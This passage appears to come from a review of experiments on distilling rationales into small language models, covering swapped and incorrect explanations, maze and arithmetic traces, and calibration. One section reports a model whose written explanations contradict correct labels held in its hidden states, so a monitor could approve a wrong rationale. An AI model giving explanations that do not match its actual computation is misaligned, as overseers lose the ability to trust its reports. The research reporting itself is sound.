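Ludan and colleagues ran this test with GPT-3 and three of their planted cues. They swapped the human explanations among training examples with the same label, so an entailment pair got the explanation for some other entailment pair. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Task | Labels only | Irrelevant explanations | Real explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
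| CREAK | 68.1 | 72.6 | 79.7 |
| e-SNLI | 75.4 | 76.6 | 84.3 |

Irrelevant explanations raised accuracy by 2.85 points on average, while real ones raised it by 10.25, so most of the benefit depended on the explanations matching their examples. Even the 2.85-point gain could be noise. With the present-tense cue on e-SNLI, irrelevant explanations lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

Ludan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant explanations may distract the model from the cue. But these explanations still carried some information about the label. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates that give away the label, and the explanations were swapped only between examples with the same label, so the templates still matched.

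On CREAK, the average correlation between the model's answers and the cues was 0.116 with irrelevant explanations and 0.253 with real ones, but the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied less on the cues. It includes a correlation of −0.427 for the cluster cue, which means that the answers were still tied to that cue but tended to go against it. If the signs are ignored, the average for irrelevant explanations is 0.401.

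Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations for 1,000 SNLI pairs and trained BART-large on them. Real explanations raised its accuracy on the hard subset by 2.0 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5. On the edited pairs, the changes were +1.8 and −2.1. Shuffled explanations did slightly better only on HANS, where the model stayed near 50% either way. These results count against the idea that writing any extra text helps by reducing overfitting.

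They also compared three kinds of true and relevant explanation for commonsense questions, such as where you would get a dog if you didn't have one. A positive explanation gives a reason for the correct answer, such as that pet stores sell animals. A negative one goes through the other options, noting for example that dogs found in a park are strays. The third kind combines the two.

| Explanations | Change on ordinary test | Change on hard subset |
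|---|---|---|
| Positive | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Combined | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Negative | −4.1 | −3.7 |

Negative and combined explanations are about twice as long as positive ones, so Ross and colleagues cut them to 96 tokens, the length of the longest positive explanation. The explanations still lowered accuracy after the cut. This is a weak control because they averaged only about 60 tokens, so the cut would have left most of them unchanged. The drop in accuracy might come from their length or from the text about wrong answers.

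### Wrong rationales with right answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* tested newer students, mainly Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on rationales that a program could guarantee were right or wrong. It used three question-answering datasets: CoTemp QA has questions about which events in a person's life overlapped, MARCO has real search queries with web passages, and bAbI has simple made-up stories.

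Each training rationale (the paper calls it a trace) had two steps: name the type of question, then quote the relevant fact. One CoTemp question asks who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace names the relation "during" and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect version names a wrong relation and quotes a wrong fact, but the correct answer still follows it. These are the students' accuracies in percent:

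| Dataset | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

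Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, but it beat training on answers alone in only two. The clearest case of learning from form is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where incorrect traces raised accuracy by 16.9 points, about three quarters of the gain from correct ones.

Training on correct traces may have worked poorly on CoTemp because the students learned to depend on their own traces and then wrote faulty ones. After this training, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation for only 47% of the test questions. A student trained on incorrect traces doesn't benefit from relying on its trace and can answer from the passage instead.

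Students often gave a wrong answer even after a correct trace. For the small Llama student, the paper reports rates of up to 51.8% on CoTemp and 94.8% on MARCO. These are probably shares of the correct traces. They can't be shares of all test questions, since the student got a third of MARCO right. On MARCO, the trace only identifies a passage, and the student still has to find the answer in it.

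The team also found no significant association between correct traces and correct answers in the students trained on incorrect traces. The paper concludes that the two are independent, which is too strong, because the test could have missed an association.

### The most useful traces were the hardest to read

In a second experiment, the team trained students for CoTemp on four kinds of trace: chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 that had passed an answer check, GPT-4o mini's summaries of those chains, its explanations of them, and the program's correct traces. R1's chains gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and the program's correct traces gave the lowest.

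Correctness may still help, because the two kinds of trace also differ in how much of the working they include. One question asks which position the politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. The R1-style trace goes through his other positions and compares their dates with his term. The program's trace names the relation and quotes the fact that he was general secretary of his party from 2018 to 2022. Everything in it is true, but it leaves out the comparison that leads to the answer.

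One hundred people then rated the traces from 1 to 5, with 25 people for each kind:

| Trace | Helped me understand the answer | Mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Program's correct trace | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Short texts are easier to read, and each person saw only five examples. Still, choosing training data by these ratings would have meant using the worst data for most of the student models.

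### Swapped traces in mazes and arithmetic

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, reports stronger evidence that models learn from form. The group trained models from scratch, without a teacher model, to find paths through mazes. The traces came from A*, a standard search program that explores the most promising squares first and records each one it visits. In the swapped version, each maze was paired with a different maze's trace, followed by its own correct path.

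The models had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes from one generating program. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on new mazes from that program and from three others:

| Training | Same program | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

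The swapped traces had nothing to do with the mazes, yet training on them helped as much as training on the correct ones. With a different set of training mazes, the swapped traces led to 89.1% accuracy on new mazes of the same kind, compared with 56.2% for the correct traces.

In a smaller experiment, the team swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first as the swapped share grew, then recovered as that share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. *Position* (2025), which argues against describing such traces as reasoning, gives the same interpretation.

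Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) got a different result with arithmetic in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. For example, the number of manatees in a salt marsh might be 3 more than another quantity. A program can check every step of a solution. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems with up to 15 steps.

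Some models trained on swapped traces. For others, the team scrambled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. Accuracy is in percent, and always answering 0 would score about 15%:

| Training traces | Up to 15 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 23 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
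| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model with swapped traces scored 81.7%, below the 87.6% of the model that had no traces. Most of the correct answers were to short problems. On problems with 20 steps, correct traces raised accuracy by 65 points, and swapped traces gave no benefit.

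Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did no harm, even though none of the resulting models' traces passed the program's check. The scrambled traces kept the names and numbers, and their later steps were intact. A trace can therefore be useful without being a valid argument, as long as it contains enough of the right material.

Training only on correct traces didn't guarantee sound reasoning either. On 23-step problems, 31.6% of that model's correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of those traces had no visible fault in their format or arithmetic, and the program found the error only by comparing them with the problem.

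Irrelevant traces helped with mazes but not with arithmetic, possibly because the maze traces are much longer, often thousands of tokens. The models and tasks also differ, and neither study tests whether length explains the difference in results.

### Task difficulty and blank rationales

For most students, the choice is between real rationales and none. Zhu and colleagues, whose rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks, found that the effect depended on how well the student did with answers alone. If that accuracy is A, the predicted change from adding rationales is

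change = 0.673 − 0.803 × A.

A student that scores 20% should gain about 51 points, one that scores 84% should see no change, and one that scores 95% should lose about 9 points. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would predict gains on every task and contradicts the paper's plot.) Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a student that already scores 95% has little room to improve.

Rationales also made the students' confidence more accurate on 12 of the 18 tasks. To measure confidence, the team sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the most common one. They then sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and computed

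calibration error = Σ (share of questions in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a student is 90% confident on 60 questions and gets 70% of them right, and is 50% confident on another 40 and gets half right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. Four of the five were mathematics tasks, where accuracy also rose sharply. Across all tasks, the changes in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97.

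To find out why rationales sometimes hurt, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with 32 to 55 blank tokens on three tasks. Accuracy returned to about the level reached by training on answers alone, so the harm came from the content of the rationales. The blank tokens gave the student extra computation before it answered, but that didn't help. The team didn't try blank tokens on mathematics, where real rationales helped most.

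They also read 100 cases in which the student trained with rationales was wrong and the one trained on answers was right. The rationale was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and only repeated the question in 23. For example, when asked to classify the question of what position Willie Davis played in baseball, the student wrote that the question was about a position and chose "entity" instead of "human being". The answer contradicted the rationale in only two cases, so these students' wrong answers were usually consistent with the bad rationales they had written.

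### Right labels with the wrong explanation

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, found that a small model can hold the correct information internally while writing an explanation that contradicts it. Their verifier, a program, labeled computer code with facts such as how its running time grows with input size. During training, a simple classifier predicted those labels from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes the explanation. The model's loss included the classifier's errors, so training pushed the model to encode the labels in a form the classifier could read.

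The classifier's average score was 98.6% with this extra loss and 28.6% without it. But when the model received code for selection sort, which puts a list in order, it generated the explanation "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". The explanation also included the wrong running time, although the model's separate label was correct. In a follow-up experiment with GPT-2, about 18% of the written explanations had the correct running time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Raising the weight of the classifier's loss from 1 to 10,000 made no difference.

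The researchers had deliberately trained the model on explanations that didn't match the code, so its mismatched explanations are unsurprising. The result still suggests that a verifier reading a model's internal states could find the right verdict there and approve a rationale whose text is wrong.

### Which explanation fits the results?

There are four main explanations for why rationales help, and they make different predictions:

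| Source of the gain | Would irrelevant rationales of the same form help? | Would rationales after the answer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation before answering | Yes, as much as real ones | No |
| Familiar style | Yes, as much as real ones | Possibly |
| Partial information | Only if something useful survives | Possibly |
| Real reasons | No | Possibly |

Extra computation fits the maze results best, since swapped traces gave the model thousands of tokens to compute with but nothing else useful. It doesn't fit the arithmetic results, where models with swapped traces did no better than models that answered immediately. It also can't explain the gains that Hsieh et al. and Wadhwa et al. found when students wrote their rationales separately or after the answer.

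The evidence that a familiar style helps comes mainly from paraphrasing, which made human solutions better training data in Chandra and colleagues' experiments. *TraceForge* (2026) similarly keeps the teacher's answer but generates new reasoning for it in the style of the student's own model family. But style can't be the whole explanation, because swapped arithmetic traces have exactly the same style as correct ones. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of a 30-point loss by deleting a single line from each chain, which hardly changes its style.

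The partial information left in altered rationales explains why performance declined gradually as more of each arithmetic trace was scrambled. It may also explain why Ludan and colleagues' irrelevant explanations, which still matched the label, helped slightly. The maze results are evidence against this explanation, because a trace from another maze contains no information about the right path.

Wrong or irrelevant rationales sometimes helped in the maze and MARCO experiments, so students don't learn only from real reasons. But real content clearly mattered in long arithmetic problems and in both older experiments that tested shortcuts. Those two experiments are the most relevant to whether students learn the right reasons, but they used human explanations and models from 2022 or earlier. None of the newer experiments combines altered rationales with a known shortcut, so they show what raises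 accuracy but not which features the student relies on.
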